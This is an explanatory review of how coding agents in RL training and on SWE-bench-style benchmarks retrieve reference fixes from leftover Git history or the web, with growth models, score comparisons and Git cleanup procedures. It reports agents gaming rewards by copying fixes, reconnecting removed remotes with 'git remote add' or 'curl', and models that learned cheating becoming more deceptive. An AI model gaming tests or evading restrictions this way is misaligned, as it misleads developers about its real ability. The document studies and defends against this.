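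In one early run, 12.33% of all CodeWorld attempts copied in this way, as did 42.84% of rewarded attempts. Attempts that copied were therefore more than five times as likely to earn a reward as those that didn't. Zhang and colleagues then removed the build folders, installed copies and duplicate source directories, along with the Git history that exposed fixes.

Leftover callers are harder to classify. Zhang and colleagues compare two attempts at a task from FeatureBench, a benchmark of the same type. The task is to add support for Iceberg tables to the data library pandas, and its summary mentions catalog configuration, filtering and column selection, which all concern reading tables. An early version of the model implemented only reading and passed 6 of 11 target tests. A later version found that pandas still had a `DataFrame.to_iceberg` method that depended on code that no longer existed.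 It wrote the missing code and passed all 11 tests.

The method is a post-fix artifact because its author wrote it for the finished feature. But a good programmer would read the surrounding code, and the agent still had to write the implementation. If the builder had also removed the method, the agent would have had less reason to think the task included writing tables, and the builder would have had to state that requirement in the task text.

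When a builder removes documentation and callers along with a feature, each deletion takes away a description of what the tests expect, and the builder has to supply it in some other form. Sometimes callers can't be deleted without breaking tests for the rest of the project. Leaving everything in place avoids this work, but the surrounding code may then show what the missing code should look like.

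*DeNovoSWE* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) removes the entire project instead of cutting out only part of it. In each of its 4,818 tasks, the agent has to write the whole repository from a document. A cleanup script deletes the source code and tests but keeps the build settings and the libraries the project needs. It then searches the Python installations for copies of the package, clears cached wheels and leftover compiler files, and replaces the `.git` directory with a new one.

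The published DeNovoSWE Docker images still contain the complete project, because the team wanted to give users as much flexibility as possible. Anyone who trains on them without first running the cleanup script gives the agent access to the answer.

### Disclosed interfaces

The task has to include some information from the fix, or a correct solution can fail. Copy-webpack-plugin, a JavaScript tool that copies files during a website build, has an issue titled "[Feature] Add order option". The developers added the feature but named the option `priority`. The hidden tests use that name, so an agent that follows the issue and calls the option `order` gets no reward.

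Jimenez and colleagues prevented tests from leaking information about the fix in SWE-bench by excluding tasks whose tests call functions or classes that the fix introduced. This also excludes many tasks that add features, since developers usually test new features by calling the new code.

Badertdinov and colleagues keep such tasks and disclose the names. They ran seven models on 300 tasks and found that the tests often depended on details that the task text didn't mention. For every task, a language model therefore reads the gold patch and the tests and lists the new or changed functions that the tests explicitly call. It gives each function's name, location, inputs and outputs, and describes its purpose in a sentence or two. Its instructions are to leave out anything the tests don't call, including internal helpers, and to skip small configuration values. For copy-webpack-plugin, the entry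 names the `priority` option and gives its default value, 0. A stricter reading of the instruction about configuration values might have left out this option, which is the one name the agent needs.

A disclosed interface describes what the tests require, while a leak explains how to implement it. The line between them isn't always clear. The entry for the WTForms task describes behavior as well as a name, specifying that a missing flag should now return `None` instead of `False`. The location field also identifies the file to edit, although finding that file is part of the work in a real repair. The tests rarely require that information, so a builder could usually leave it out.

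Withholding interfaces has a drawback too, because it can make tasks so hard that almost no attempt solves them, which gives a model little to learn from. Badertdinov and colleagues label tasks that have problems such as unstated names, vague requirements or tests that depend on unrelated code. Gemini 3 Flash solved 34% of the clean tasks within three attempts but only 4% of the labeled ones. The comparison covers all these problems together, so it doesn't show how much of the gap comes from unstated names.

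SWE-rebench V2 stores the interface descriptions in a separate field from the issue. Each team that trains on the collection decides whether to show them to the agent, so two teams can use the same tasks at quite different levels of difficulty.

The same information can also leak by accident. When Zarov and colleagues trained on SWE-rebench V2, their environment returned a list of the hidden tests and their results after every failed submission. Test names can be very specific, and one for copy-webpack-plugin contains a complete valid setting, including `"priority":5`. An agent could submit an empty patch, read the list and then write code to match. Zarov and colleagues found that 60 of their environments returned some part of the reference solution or tests in this or a similar way. The feedback now includes only whether the solution is correct, scores and counts.

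Describing a whole repository involves many more choices about what to disclose. Zhao and colleagues make these choices by running the test suite and recording which functions and classes it uses. Their document describes in detail everything the tests call directly. It also covers code the tests reach indirectly, but only if that code affects results visible to the tests. It omits other internal code so the agent can design that part itself.

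One agent drafts each chapter from the original source. A second checks whether the chapter omits anything the tests need and whether it gives so much implementation detail that the task becomes trivial, and a third makes corrections. The checks repeat until the second agent finds no serious gaps or the process reaches a fixed limit. Each chapter takes several model runs, compared with a single short text for an ordinary task. All three agents can read the original code, so how much of it ends up in the document depends on how well the second agent judges what to leave out.

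## What reinforcement learning does when the fix can be looked up

When a repository still contains the fix, reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to look it up. Each successful lookup is rewarded, so lookups become more common in the next batch and earn still more rewards there. According to *MiMo-V2.6*, scores can rise in this way without any improvement at the task itself. Lookups also inflate the score when a laboratory is only testing a model, but they don't make later lookups more likely.

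### How one lookup earns credit

Developers usually train coding agents with a policy-gradient method. The method computes an advantage for each rollout, which measures how much better or worse the rollout did than expected. The update then raises the probability of what the model wrote in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers it for rollouts with a negative one.

Liu and colleagues set the expectation in a common way. The model attempts the same task G times, and the program subtracts the group's mean reward from each rollout's own reward:

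A_i = R_i − (R_1 + R_2 + ... + R_G) / G

Here R_i is the usual reward of 1 or 0, and G is 8 in their full-size runs. GRPO, the best-known method of this kind, also divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, but Liu and colleagues skip this step. Zhang and colleagues compare each rollout with the mean of the other seven, which only makes every advantage one-seventh larger.

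Suppose eight rollouts attempt the same bug. One runs `git log --all`, finds the fix commit, copies it and passes the tests. The other seven work from the code, and two of them pass. The mean reward is 3/8, or 0.375. Subtracting it gives each of the three passing rollouts, including the one that copied the fix, an advantage of +0.625, and each of the five failures −0.375. The advantages in a group add up to zero, so the seven rollouts that worked from the code total −0.625. On balance, this update makes lookups more likely and working from the code less likely.

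The advantage applies to every token (a word or piece of a word) the model wrote during the rollout, whether or not the token helped. So the command that searched the history and the lines copied from the fix become more likely, along with any sensible debugging that came before them.

How much credit a lookup earns depends on the rest of the group. The examples below assume that every lookup passes.

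| Eight rollouts at one task | Mean reward | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lookups, 2 honest passes | 0.25 | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| 1 lookup, 2 honest passes | 0.375 | +0.625 | −0.375 |
| 1 lookup, no honest passes | 0.125 | +0.875 | −0.125 |
| 4 lookups, 1 honest pass | 0.625 | +0.375 | −0.625 |
| 8 lookups | 1 | 0 | no failures |

A single rollout that looks up the fix gets the largest advantage when every honest attempt in its group fails. GRPO widens the difference by also dividing by the group's standard deviation, which turns the +0.875 into about 2.6 but the +0.625 into only 1.3. Tasks this hard can make up much of a training set. Zhang and colleagues found that 2,559 of 3,096 feature-development tasks (83%) produced no success in eight initial attempts. When all eight attempts in a group fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing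 from the group. If one agent instead finds the answer on the disk, its rollout is the only one that the update reinforces.

Lookups have to occur before training can reinforce them, but the first ones don't have to be common or deliberate. If 5% of rollouts contain a lookup, about a third of groups of eight rollouts include at least one (1 − 0.95^8 = 0.34). A model that never looks up a fix during training may not learn to use the repository history. *SWE-Master* (2026), which blocked lookups throughout training, suggests this is why its model's score fell slightly when the block was lifted.

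### A simple growth model

A short calculation illustrates how quickly lookups can become dominant, though it leaves out most of what happens in a real training run.

Divide all rollouts into lookups, with share x, and honest attempts, with share 1 − x. Let lookups earn d more reward on average. A lookup then beats the average rollout by (1 − x)d. If the share of lookups grows in proportion to this margin, then

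dx/dt = x(1 − x)d

where t is training time in arbitrary units. Biologists use the same equation for a variant that spreads through a population because of a constant advantage. The solution is simplest in terms of the odds, x/(1 − x), which grow by the factor e^d in each unit of time:

x/(1 − x) = e^(dt) · x₀/(1 − x₀)

Liu and colleagues measured a reward difference of 0.30 in a run where the share of lookups rose from about 5% to 99%. The odds of a lookup thus rose from about 1:19 to 99:1, a factor of 1,881. With d = 0.30, this takes ln(1,881)/0.30 = 25.1 units of time. In the actual run, it took 190 training steps, from step 10 to step 200, so one unit is about 7.6 steps.

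| Time t | Share of lookups | Corresponding training step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 10 |
| 5 | 19% | 48 |
| 10 | 51% | 86 |
| 15 | 83% | 123 |
| 20 | 96% | 161 |
| 25.1 | 99% | 200 |

The first and last rows match the run because they were inputs to the calculation, so only the rows between them are predictions. A developer who read 20 trajectories at step 10 would expect to find one lookup and might dismiss it as an oddity. About 75 steps later, half of the trajectories would contain a lookup.

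The calculation keeps d fixed, but in practice d would shrink as honest attempts improved and grow as the agent got better at searching. The calculation also treats all tasks alike, although a lookup helps little on a task the model can already solve.

### What happened in real training runs

The run behind these numbers used a model with 9 billion parameters, and its containers still held the later history. In 39% of the rollouts, the agent issued a Git command that reached past the base commit. Liu and colleagues call this the dominant reward hack on that set of tasks. As noted above, they explain that training reinforces any channel that raises the reward until nearly every rollout uses it.

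The 39% is a rough check on the growth model, which predicts an average share of about 60% between steps 10 and 200. If the 39% covers the same period, lookups must have stayed rare for longer than the model predicts and then spread faster. One possible reason is that early searches often missed the fix, so d was small at first and grew with practice.

Liu and colleagues counted a rollout as soon as the agent ran a command such as `git log --all`, even if the output didn't contain the fix or the agent ignored it. The 99% is therefore an upper limit on the share of rollouts that copied a fix through Git. Gui would count many of these commands as ordinary work. But there is no obvious reason for ordinary browsing to rise from one rollout in 20 to nearly all of them, so the increase is better evidence than the level at any one step.

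The reward difference is harder to interpret. Liu and colleagues report a permutation test with p < 0.0001, meaning that randomly reshuffled data would produce a difference this large less than once in 10,000 tries. This rules out chance but not other explanations, and they don't describe which rollouts they compared. If they pooled the whole run, part of the 0.30 may come from general training progress, since later rollouts contained more lookups and also came from a better-trained model. The figure could also be too low. If the agent searched mostly on hard tasks, where it was less likely to succeed anyway, the lookups helped by more than 0.30. The figure is therefore best treated as a rough estimate.

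There is some evidence that the habit came from training and isn't typical of models this small. In a separate test that left the history in place, Liu and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-9B exploited the history much less than a 27B model did.

In the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), Xiao, Xia and colleagues at the electronics company Xiaomi describe the same tendency in Qwen3-32B. They trained the model in images that still contained the later commits and counted keywords such as "git log --all" in its trajectories. They plot the counts over training and conclude that the model tended to earn rewards by looking at future commits. They give no rates in the text, and a keyword count has the same weakness as Liu and colleagues' measure. It can also miss lookups that use commands not on the list. The result still matters because it comes from another laboratory and a model more than three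 times as large. Xiao and colleagues then cleaned their training images and report that their released model showed no reward hacking. However, *MiMo-V2.6*, a report on a successor model, mentions a tendency toward reward hacking in early experiments.

Other teams describe the behavior without measuring its growth. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026), a report on a training framework, says that agents obtained the reference code during training by finding the fix commit in the Git history or downloading the project's source from GitHub.

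Removing one source of the fix can also lead agents to use another. Cao, Chen and colleagues report in the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) that they removed remotes, branches and tags from their training repositories. Later in training, the agents began to reconnect the repositories to GitHub with `git remote add`, or to fetch the history with `git clone` or `curl`. This can happen because the advantage formula gives the same credit to a fix from GitHub as to one from the local disk, so training can reinforce the use of any source that still works.

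### What the reward curve hides

Developers follow a training run mainly through its mean reward, which lookups raise. In the growth model, a rise in the lookup rate from 5% to 99% adds 0.94 × 0.30 = 0.28 to the mean reward, so the run looks very successful on a chart even if the agent gets no better at debugging.

*The Verification Horizon* shows how far the two can diverge. The researchers trained Qwen-Turbo with and without a monitor that penalized rollouts for obtaining information in suspicious ways, such as opening the original pull request. They then tested both versions on three benchmarks and recorded which passing rollouts the monitor would flag. Adding the flagged and unflagged passes gives the ordinary pass rate.

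| Benchmark | Without monitor: all passes | Without monitor: unflagged passes | With monitor: all passes | With monitor: unflagged passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 77.8% | 36.5% | 65.7% | 65.0% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 74.5% | 50.7% | 67.2% | 66.3% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 54.0% | 33.4% | 50.4% | 50.3% |

The model trained without the monitor has a higher pass rate than the one trained with it on every benchmark when all passes count, but a lower one when only unflagged passes count. Its ordinary pass rate could keep rising during training even as unflagged passes fell sharply toward the end. The team had already removed later history from its training repositories, so this experiment concerns lookups and similar shortcuts in general, not history mining in particular.

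Developers usually guard against a misleading reward by testing the model on a separate benchmark, but this doesn't help if the benchmark has the same leak. Zhang and colleagues found agents exploiting leftover answers in both training and evaluation trajectories. In one evaluation case, a Django task from SWE-bench Verified, the agent retrieved the fix with `git show`, changed the function to match and checked the result. When training and evaluation share the leak, developers see the training reward and the benchmark score rise together and have little reason to doubt either.

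Zhang and colleagues give a rate only for code copied in CodeWorld, not for Git lookups. They also don't show that training caused the lookups during evaluation, since an agent can find a fix left in a benchmark even if it never looked one up during training.

### Less practice at debugging

As lookups become more common, the model gets less training in what the tasks were meant to teach. Fewer rollouts contain an honest attempt, and the honest repairs that remain are reinforced less. In the earlier table, a pass has an advantage of +0.75 in a group without lookups but only +0.375 in a group with four. An honest failure gets −0.625 instead of −0.25, even if the agent had nearly found the bug. Once all eight rollouts copy the fix, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing.

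Looking up fixes can also distort task selection. Liu and colleagues, who use cleaned repositories, permanently retire a task once all eight rollouts in a group solve it, which saves computing time for harder tasks. In a leaky environment, this rule would retire a bug the agent had never worked out if all eight rollouts copied the fix. Zhang and colleagues permanently move a task out of the unsolved pool after its first success, so one lookup would be enough to mislabel it.

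None of these studies measures how much a model's ability to solve tasks without shortcuts declines this way. The closest figures are in *The Verification Horizon*, where the model trained without the monitor had 36.5% unflagged passes and 41.4% flagged ones on SWE-bench Verified. Without shortcuts, its score could be anywhere from 36.5%, if it would have failed all the flagged tasks, to 77.8%, if it would have solved them all, which is higher than the monitored model's score. Narrowing this range would require running both models with every shortcut closed.

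Liu and colleagues measured the effect of another kind of undeserved reward. They trained a 4B model twice on the same 4,889 tasks, once with the original tests and once with tests strengthened to reject wrong patches that used to pass. With the stronger tests, the model reached 59.1% on SWE-bench Verified after 200 steps. With the original tests, its best score through step 350 was 55.5%. Rewarding bad solutions therefore made the model less capable. Rewarding lookups could do less harm, because a copied fix is at least correct code, or more harm, because an agent that copies it may skip the debugging altogether.

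Models may also lose skills they stop practicing. Liu and colleagues checked this in clean environments by retesting models on tasks they had mastered and no longer trained on. Between steps 350 and 500, the 4B model's mean reward on these tasks fell from about 0.95 to 0.85, while the 9B model's stayed at about 0.97. A model's size may therefore partly determine whether it keeps its debugging skill after it switches to looking up fixes.

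### Undoing the habit

A laboratory that finds a leak in a benchmark can clean the images and rerun the test. It can also count lookups in old training rollouts as failures and draw a more accurate reward curve, but neither step changes the model. Liu and colleagues point out that a tighter test setup can correct an inflated score, but a model that has learned to retrieve fixes needs retraining. Gui saw current models search for fixes in repositories that no longer held any and attributes this to leaky training, but did not train any models to test the idea.

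The simplest form of retraining is to fix the environment and restart from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model from before the problem. Zhang and colleagues did this three times because of a different fault, a lenient grader that rewarded malformed tool calls. The reward collapsed or declined each time, which alerted them, and each restart discarded fewer than 30 steps. Lookups raise the reward, so they produce no such warning. In Liu and colleagues' 9B run, 5% of rollouts already contained a suspicious command at step 10, so restarting from a model with few lookups would have discarded almost the whole run.

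Continuing to train in cleaned repositories takes fewer resources but may work slowly, because a search that finds nothing wastes only a few commands and the agent can still solve the task. In the cleaned training repositories of *The Verification Horizon*, rollouts with history mining passed 56.6% of the time, compared with about 61% for the others. In the growth model, a disadvantage of this size takes about seven times as long to lower the share from 99% to 5% as an advantage of 0.30 takes to raise it from 5% to 99%. The true effect of a failed search is uncertain, since agents may search more when a task is hard. An explicit penalty for lookups, like the one in that study's monitored run, discourages them more strongly.

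A learned shortcut may also affect behavior outside coding tasks. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues found that models that learned to cheat in coding environments also became more likely to deceive people, cooperate with malicious users and sabotage work. The cheats they studied made the tests report success for code that didn't work, for example by ending the program before the tests ran. They did not study history mining.

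## How much the leak raises test scores

If a benchmark's repositories still contain the fixes, a model's score includes bugs it fixed by looking up the answer as well as those it solved itself. Several teams have measured how much this raises scores by removing the later history and retesting the same models. When they removed only the history, most scores barely changed, but one fell by more than 14 points. The largest reported drops come from tests that also blocked web access, so they don't measure the effect of the history alone.

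### A fair comparison

A fair comparison changes only whether later history is on the disk. The model and its settings, the task text, the working files, the history up to the base commit and the harness (the program that connects the model to its tools) all stay the same. Changing the harness can move a score more than the leak does. When CAIS tested GPT-5.4 on SWE-bench Pro with the leaks closed, the model solved 50.5% of the tasks in a command-line-only harness and 54.7% in Codex, OpenAI's own harness. Subtracting one team's score on cleaned repositories from another team's published score therefore doesn't measure the leak's effect.

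Each test also needs repeating, because an agent that attempts the same task twice may pass once and fail once. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), a revised edition of the benchmark from Scale AI, tested three models in three harnesses on 642 tasks. The choice of task accounted for 32% of the variation in passes and failures, and the model and harness together for about 3%. The other 65% includes luck in individual runs, and much of that luck averages out over hundreds of tasks. *Chronos Enables Code Agents to Reason over Software Evolution* (2026) reports five runs of one setup on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, with scores between 79.6% and 80.6%, so a one-point difference between two single runs can be chance.

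### Why counting lookups gives a different answer

It is cheaper to run the test once and count the trajectories in which the agent looked up the fix. But this count measures something else. Let h be the share of runs with a lookup, q the pass rate of those runs, and s the pass rate the same runs would have had without access to the fix. Then:

successful lookups = h × q

rise in score = h × (q − s)

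The number of tasks on which an agent copies the fix overstates how much the leak raises its score, because the agent would have solved some of those tasks anyway. Dan and colleagues give an example that involves GitHub rather than the local history. On the original SWE-bench Pro, a frontier model copied the reference solution from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved, or 48% of the benchmark's 731 tasks. With GitHub blocked, it still solved 237 of those 351, so it lost 114 tasks, or 15.6 points, less than a third of what the count suggests.

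Even the 15.6 points may be too high, because some passes turn into failures by chance on any rerun. A fair comparison also reruns the failures, some of which turn into passes. Dan and colleagues cite such a comparison from SWE-Bench Pro Verified, another team's repair of the benchmark, which blocks code-hosting sites and hides test files. With the leaks blocked, 186 of one model's passes became failures and only 15 of its failures became passes, whereas chance alone would have produced roughly equal numbers.

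Counts also depend on which commands qualify. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) forbids `git log` and `git show` during evaluation. For agent programs in which the team couldn't fully disable these commands, it marks a successful run as failed if either one appears in the trajectory. This rule also fails successful runs in which the agent only read the earlier history, so the score can be too low even in a clean repository.

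Gui found that searches for the fix were concentrated on the hardest tasks. Comparing runs that searched with runs that didn't, even within a single test, can therefore make lookups appear less useful than they are, as in the training runs.

### Removing only the history

Gupta and colleagues at Amazon Web Services made the most detailed comparison. They tested models on all 731 tasks of SWE-bench Pro, both in the public containers and in cleaned copies with identical working files. The agents had no internet access, so they could look up a fix only on the local disk. The scores for the public containers are averages over five runs.

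Of 13 models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, three clearly lost points in the cleaned copies:

- Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 57.45% to 50.58%, a loss of 6.87 points.
- Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 53.67% to 50.01%, a loss of 3.66 points.
- GPT-5.4 fell from 59.90% to 56.58%, a loss of 3.32 points.

The 95% intervals for the three scores in the public containers are about ±1.6 points. Gupta and colleagues don't report intervals for the same models' cleaned scores. If the cleaned scores are equally precise, the margin for the difference between two scores is about 2.3 points (1.6 × √2), and all three losses exceed it. The other ten models' changes range from a loss of 1.12 points to a gain of 0.61, well within that margin.

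These losses are large enough to change rankings. Opus 4.6 ranked third of the 13 models in the public containers but eighth in the cleaned ones. It outscored its predecessor, Opus 4.5, in the public containers but scored below it in the cleaned ones.

Gupta and colleagues also counted the successful runs in which the agent used `git show` on the exact fix commit. For Opus 4.6, these made up 4.67% of the benchmark, less than the 6.87 points it lost. The loss can be larger because the count is deliberately narrow. It leaves out runs in which the agent reads the fix in the output of `git log -p`, compares its files with a later branch or tag, opens a later commit containing the same lines, or learns from a commit message alone which part of the code to change. Noise may also explain some of the difference between the two figures, which is about as large as the margin above.

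GPT-5.4's count was higher than its loss (5.33% against 3.32 points). Some of its agents would presumably have passed without seeing the fix. Others may have seen it but kept the patch they had already written.

The team tested four Qwen models separately, and one of them, Qwen3-Coder-Next, lost far more than Opus 4.6. With its ordinary prompt, its score fell 14.36 points, from 57.75% to 43.39%. The paper's introduction leaves this result out and gives 6.9 points as the largest effect. The large loss is consistent with the model developers' report that agents learned to fetch project histories from GitHub during training.

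Gupta and colleagues also tested how large the effect could become by running the Qwen models with a prompt that required them to consult the history. Before editing a file, the agent had to run `git log -p` and `git blame` on it. For each symbol named in the task, it had to run `git log -S` with `--all`, which includes later commits.

| Model | Public containers, ordinary prompt | Public containers, told to use history | Cleaned containers, ordinary prompt |
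|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder Next | 57.75% ± 1.60 | 64.51% ± 1.55 | 43.39% ± 1.60 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 51.40% ± 1.62 | 66.81% ± 1.52 | 49.68% ± 1.62 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 47.44% ± 1.61 | 55.51% ± 1.61 | 47.68% ± 1.61 |
| Qwen3.6 35B-A3B | 46.70% ± 1.61 | 48.91% ± 1.62 | 45.22% ± 1.61 |

With these instructions, Qwen3-Coder Next scored 21.12 points higher than in the cleaned containers, and Qwen3.6 27B scored 17.13 points higher. These comparisons change the prompt as well as the history. Reading earlier commits might help an honest agent too, and the team reports no cleaned runs with the new prompt to measure this. Still, the leak probably accounts for most of the gain, because Gupta and colleagues estimate leakage at 27.60 points for Qwen3-Coder Next and 23.14 for Qwen3.6 27B, more than the whole gain in each case.

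Zheng and colleagues made a similar comparison on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Multilingual. They ran eight models in the OpenClaw harness before and after removing the later history, with outside network access blocked. Claude Opus 4.7 lost 8.0 points, Kimi 2.6 lost 5.0, and Qwen 3.6-flash lost 2.0.

Each setting was run only once, so the individual figures are rough. A loss of 2.0 points is six tasks, which could be luck. The direction of the effect is more certain, because none of the eight models scored higher after the cleaning. If the cleaning had no effect, this would happen in only about one in 256 experiments, or somewhat more often if some scores tied.

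### Closing the history and the web together

Two other studies removed the later repository history and blocked the network at the same time. In one, Liu and colleagues ran Qwen3.8-27B on 60 SWE-bench Pro trials under these restrictions, and again with both the history and the network available. The model solved 30 (50.0%) with the restrictions and 39 (65.0%) without them.

With so few trials, the 95% margin on this 15-point difference is about 17 points if the trials are independent, so the scores alone don't rule out chance. The trajectories are stronger evidence. In the open setting, 19 of the 39 successes used a loophole, while the audit found no loophole use in the closed setting. The agent took the fix commit's ID from the Git history in 17 of those 19 runs and downloaded the project's source in 7, so it did both in at least 5. Since opening the environment added 9 successes, roughly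 half of the 19 would probably have passed anyway.

The best-known figures come from Jain's post for Cursor. A language model audited 731 SWE-bench Pro trajectories from Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest reasoning setting. The auditing model saw the task and the full trajectory but not whether the run had passed. In 57% of the trajectories, the agent found the merged pull request or the repaired file on the web and reproduced the fix. In 9%, it mined the repository's history. Among successful runs, 63% had retrieved the fix. Cursor's page gives the 57% as a share of all trajectories, though Liu and colleagues later described it as a share of the cheating runs.

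Cursor then replaced each repository's history with a single commit and blocked the web, apart from approved package registries. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%, the largest drop in the study. Cursor sells Composer in competition with the other models it tested, and the post also promotes its private benchmark, CursorBench, so the company has a commercial interest in showing that public benchmarks are unreliable. However, these results don't make Composer look good either.

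The fall of 14.1 points for Opus 4.8 doesn't measure the effect of history alone, and the 9% can't be used to calculate that effect. An agent that finds the fix on the web doesn't need the history, and it can turn to the web if the history is removed. In an audit of OpenSWE tasks, Zarov and colleagues removed the later history, and agents in 24 of 66 sessions then fetched the repository or the pull request's changes from GitHub. Removing the history while leaving the web open could therefore have little effect on the score, even if agents had often used the history.

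Separating the effects of the two routes would take four tests of the same model: with both open, with only the history open, with only the web open, and with both closed. Cursor ran only the first and the last. Its single commit also removed the history before the base commit, which an agent might have used legitimately, so some of the drop in score may not be due to the leak.

### Why the results differ

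| Study | Benchmark | Model | Route closed | Change in score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues | SWE-bench Pro | Qwen3-Coder Next | history | −14.36 |
| | | Opus 4.6 | history | −6.87 |
| | | Sonnet 4.6 | history | −3.66 |
| | | GPT-5.4 | history | −3.32 |
| | | ten others outside the Qwen family | history | −1.12 to +0.61 |
| Zheng and colleagues | SWE-bench Multilingual | Opus 4.7 | history | −8.0 |
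| | | Kimi 2.6 | history | −5.0 |
| | | Qwen 3.6-flash | history | −2.0 |
| Liu and colleagues | SWE-bench Pro, 60 trials | Qwen3.8-27B | history and web | −15.0 |
| Jain | SWE-bench Pro | Composer 2.5 | history and web | −20.7 |
| | | Opus 4.8 (max) | history and web | −14.1 |
| | | Opus 4.6 | history and web | less than 1 |
| | SWE-bench Multilingual | Opus 4.8 (max) | history and web | −9.1 |
| | | Composer 2.5 | history and web | −7.5 |

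Models differ in how often they look for the fix. In Cursor's tests on SWE-bench Multilingual, the loss grew with each version of Claude Opus, from 0.3 points for 4.6 to 4.3 for 4.7 and 9.1 for 4.8, all at the highest reasoning setting. GPT-5.5 lost between 1.1 and 3.4 points, depending on the setting. But newer models don't always search more. When Dan and colleagues left the network open, Opus 5 contacted code-hosting sites in only 5% of its runs. They used a different harness and a revised set of tasks, so this figure isn't directly comparable with Cursor's 57%.

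Models also differ in how much a lookup helps them. Cursor's percentages imply that Opus 4.8 retrieved the fix in about 400 successful runs on SWE-bench Pro, but it solved only about 100 fewer tasks when both routes were closed, so it could apparently have solved roughly three-quarters of those bugs without the fix. Qwen3-Coder Next lost 14.36 points against an estimated leakage of 18.11, so it seems to have needed most of the fixes it found. The better a model is at repairing bugs, the more a count of lookups overstates the effect on its score. On the revised SWE-bench Pro, Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the tasks without access to the fixes, so a leak could add at most 0.6 points.

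How much the leak inflates a model's score also depends on the prompt and harness, which may explain the conflicting results for Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Pro. The model lost 6.87 points when Gupta and colleagues removed only the history, but less than one point when Cursor closed both routes. Jain notes that agents tried to cheat more often when Cursor instructed them to keep working. Qwen3.5 27B gained nothing from the leak with its ordinary prompt, but scored 7.83 points above its cleaned result when told to use the history.

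The age of a task probably affects how much the leak raises scores, but the evidence is thin, and none of these studies breaks down its results by task age. An older bug has more later releases that contain its fix, and the sandbox may include one of them. In a task from a 2019 issue in jq, a JSON processing tool, Cursor's agent tried to reproduce the bug with the system's installed copy of jq. That copy already had the fix, so the bug didn't appear, and the agent went looking for the existing solution. Older fixes are also more likely to be in a model's training data, in which case the agent may not need to search for them.

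Flawed tasks may be one reason that Cursor found larger losses on SWE-bench Pro than on SWE-bench Multilingual. Dan and colleagues found that the main defect in 141 of the 731 original Pro tasks was that the tests required something the instructions didn't mention. An agent can pass such tests by copying the developers' code, so some of the points lost on Pro may come from tasks where the agent could fix the bug but had no fair way to pass the tests.

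## Removing the later history

Builders have three ways to keep the developers' fix off the agent's disk. They can delete the later history from a full clone, download only the base commit and its ancestors, or discard the project's Git records and start a new repository. All three can leave the working files unchanged, but they differ in how much earlier history the agent keeps, how long they take, how much space they need and what else they break.

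For example, a project might have five commits, A through E. C is the base commit, D is the fix commit and E is a later one. An old release tag, v1.0, points to B, and a newer tag, v2.0, points to E.

```
A  <---  B  <---  C  <---  D  <---  E
         |        |                 |
     tag v1.0    HEAD             main
                              origin/main
                               tag v2.0
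```

The builder has cloned the project from GitHub and run `git checkout` with C's ID, so the files on disk match C, but the clone still contains the later commits. `git log --all` lists all five commits, and `git show v2.0~1` prints the fix, because `v2.0~1` means the parent of the commit tagged v2.0.

### Deleting references and pruning

Liu and colleagues clean each container in five steps before the agent starts:

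1. Detach `HEAD`, so that it points straight to the base commit instead of to a branch.
2. Delete every reference with `git update-ref -d`.
3. Remove every remote.
4. Empty the reflogs with `git reflog expire --expire=now --all`.
5. Delete everything unreachable with `git gc --prune=now`.

The table follows the fix through these steps and shows what goes wrong if the builder leaves one out.

| After this step | `git log --all` lists | How the agent can still read D | If the builder skips only this step |
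|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A, B, C, D, E | through `main`, `origin/main` or v2.0 | |
| 1. Detach `HEAD` | A, B, C, D, E | the same | after a hard reset, Git loses A, B and C too |
| 2. Delete references | A, B, C | `git reflog` gives E's ID, and D is E's parent | v2.0 and `main` still lead to D, so Git keeps it |
| 3. Remove remotes | A, B, C | the same | with network access, `git fetch` downloads D again |
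| 4. Empty reflogs | A, B, C | `git fsck` lists E as a dangling commit | the reflog still lists E, so Git keeps D |
| 5. Prune | A, B, C | not from this repository | D stays in storage |

From step 2 on, the output of `git log --all` stays the same and omits the fix, but the fix remains on disk until step 5. *Code Isn't Memory* (2026), a study of whether a codebase index helps a coding agent, justifies pruning on the grounds that `git show` with a commit's ID still works after the references are gone.

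Pruning has to come last, because Git keeps every commit it can reach from the references and reflogs that exist at that moment. If the builder prunes while the v2.0 tag still exists, D and E stay in storage even after the tag is deleted. The builder also has to empty the reflogs after the last command that moves `HEAD`, because each move adds an entry with both the old and new positions. If the builder empties them first and then moves from E to C, the new entry contains E's ID.

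Detaching `HEAD` first protects the base commit if the builder used `git reset --hard`, which leaves `HEAD` attached to `main`. Without this step, step 2 would delete the branch that leads to the base commit. (`git branch -D` won't delete the current branch, but `git update-ref -d` will.) With no reference to C, step 5 would then remove A, B and C along with D and E. The files would still be on disk, but Git would treat all of them as new, and the harness could no longer identify the agent's changes. In the example, detaching `HEAD` changes nothing because checking out a commit by its ID already detaches it.

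Later history can survive even the full sequence in a few unusual setups. According to the Git manual, garbage collection can skip packfiles that are marked with a `.keep` file or are larger than a limit called `gc.bigPackThreshold`. A fresh clone normally has no `.keep` files and no such limit. Pruning also doesn't remove objects that a repository borrows from another clone through an `alternates` file. The setup for *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (2026), a comparison of agent tools, deletes that file too. Before deleting it, a builder has to copy over any borrowed objects that the base commit needs, or Git can't read that commit.

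Letting Git delete the later history is safer than removing packfiles by hand. Git caches commit IDs and parent links in a separate commit-graph file, and `git gc` rewrites that file by default. A script that only deletes packfiles could leave the old commit-graph file behind, with the fix commit's ID still in it.

Liu and colleagues let the rollout go ahead even if one of the five steps fails, so that a slow garbage collection can't end it. A failed prune therefore triggers no warning, so they test the result separately.

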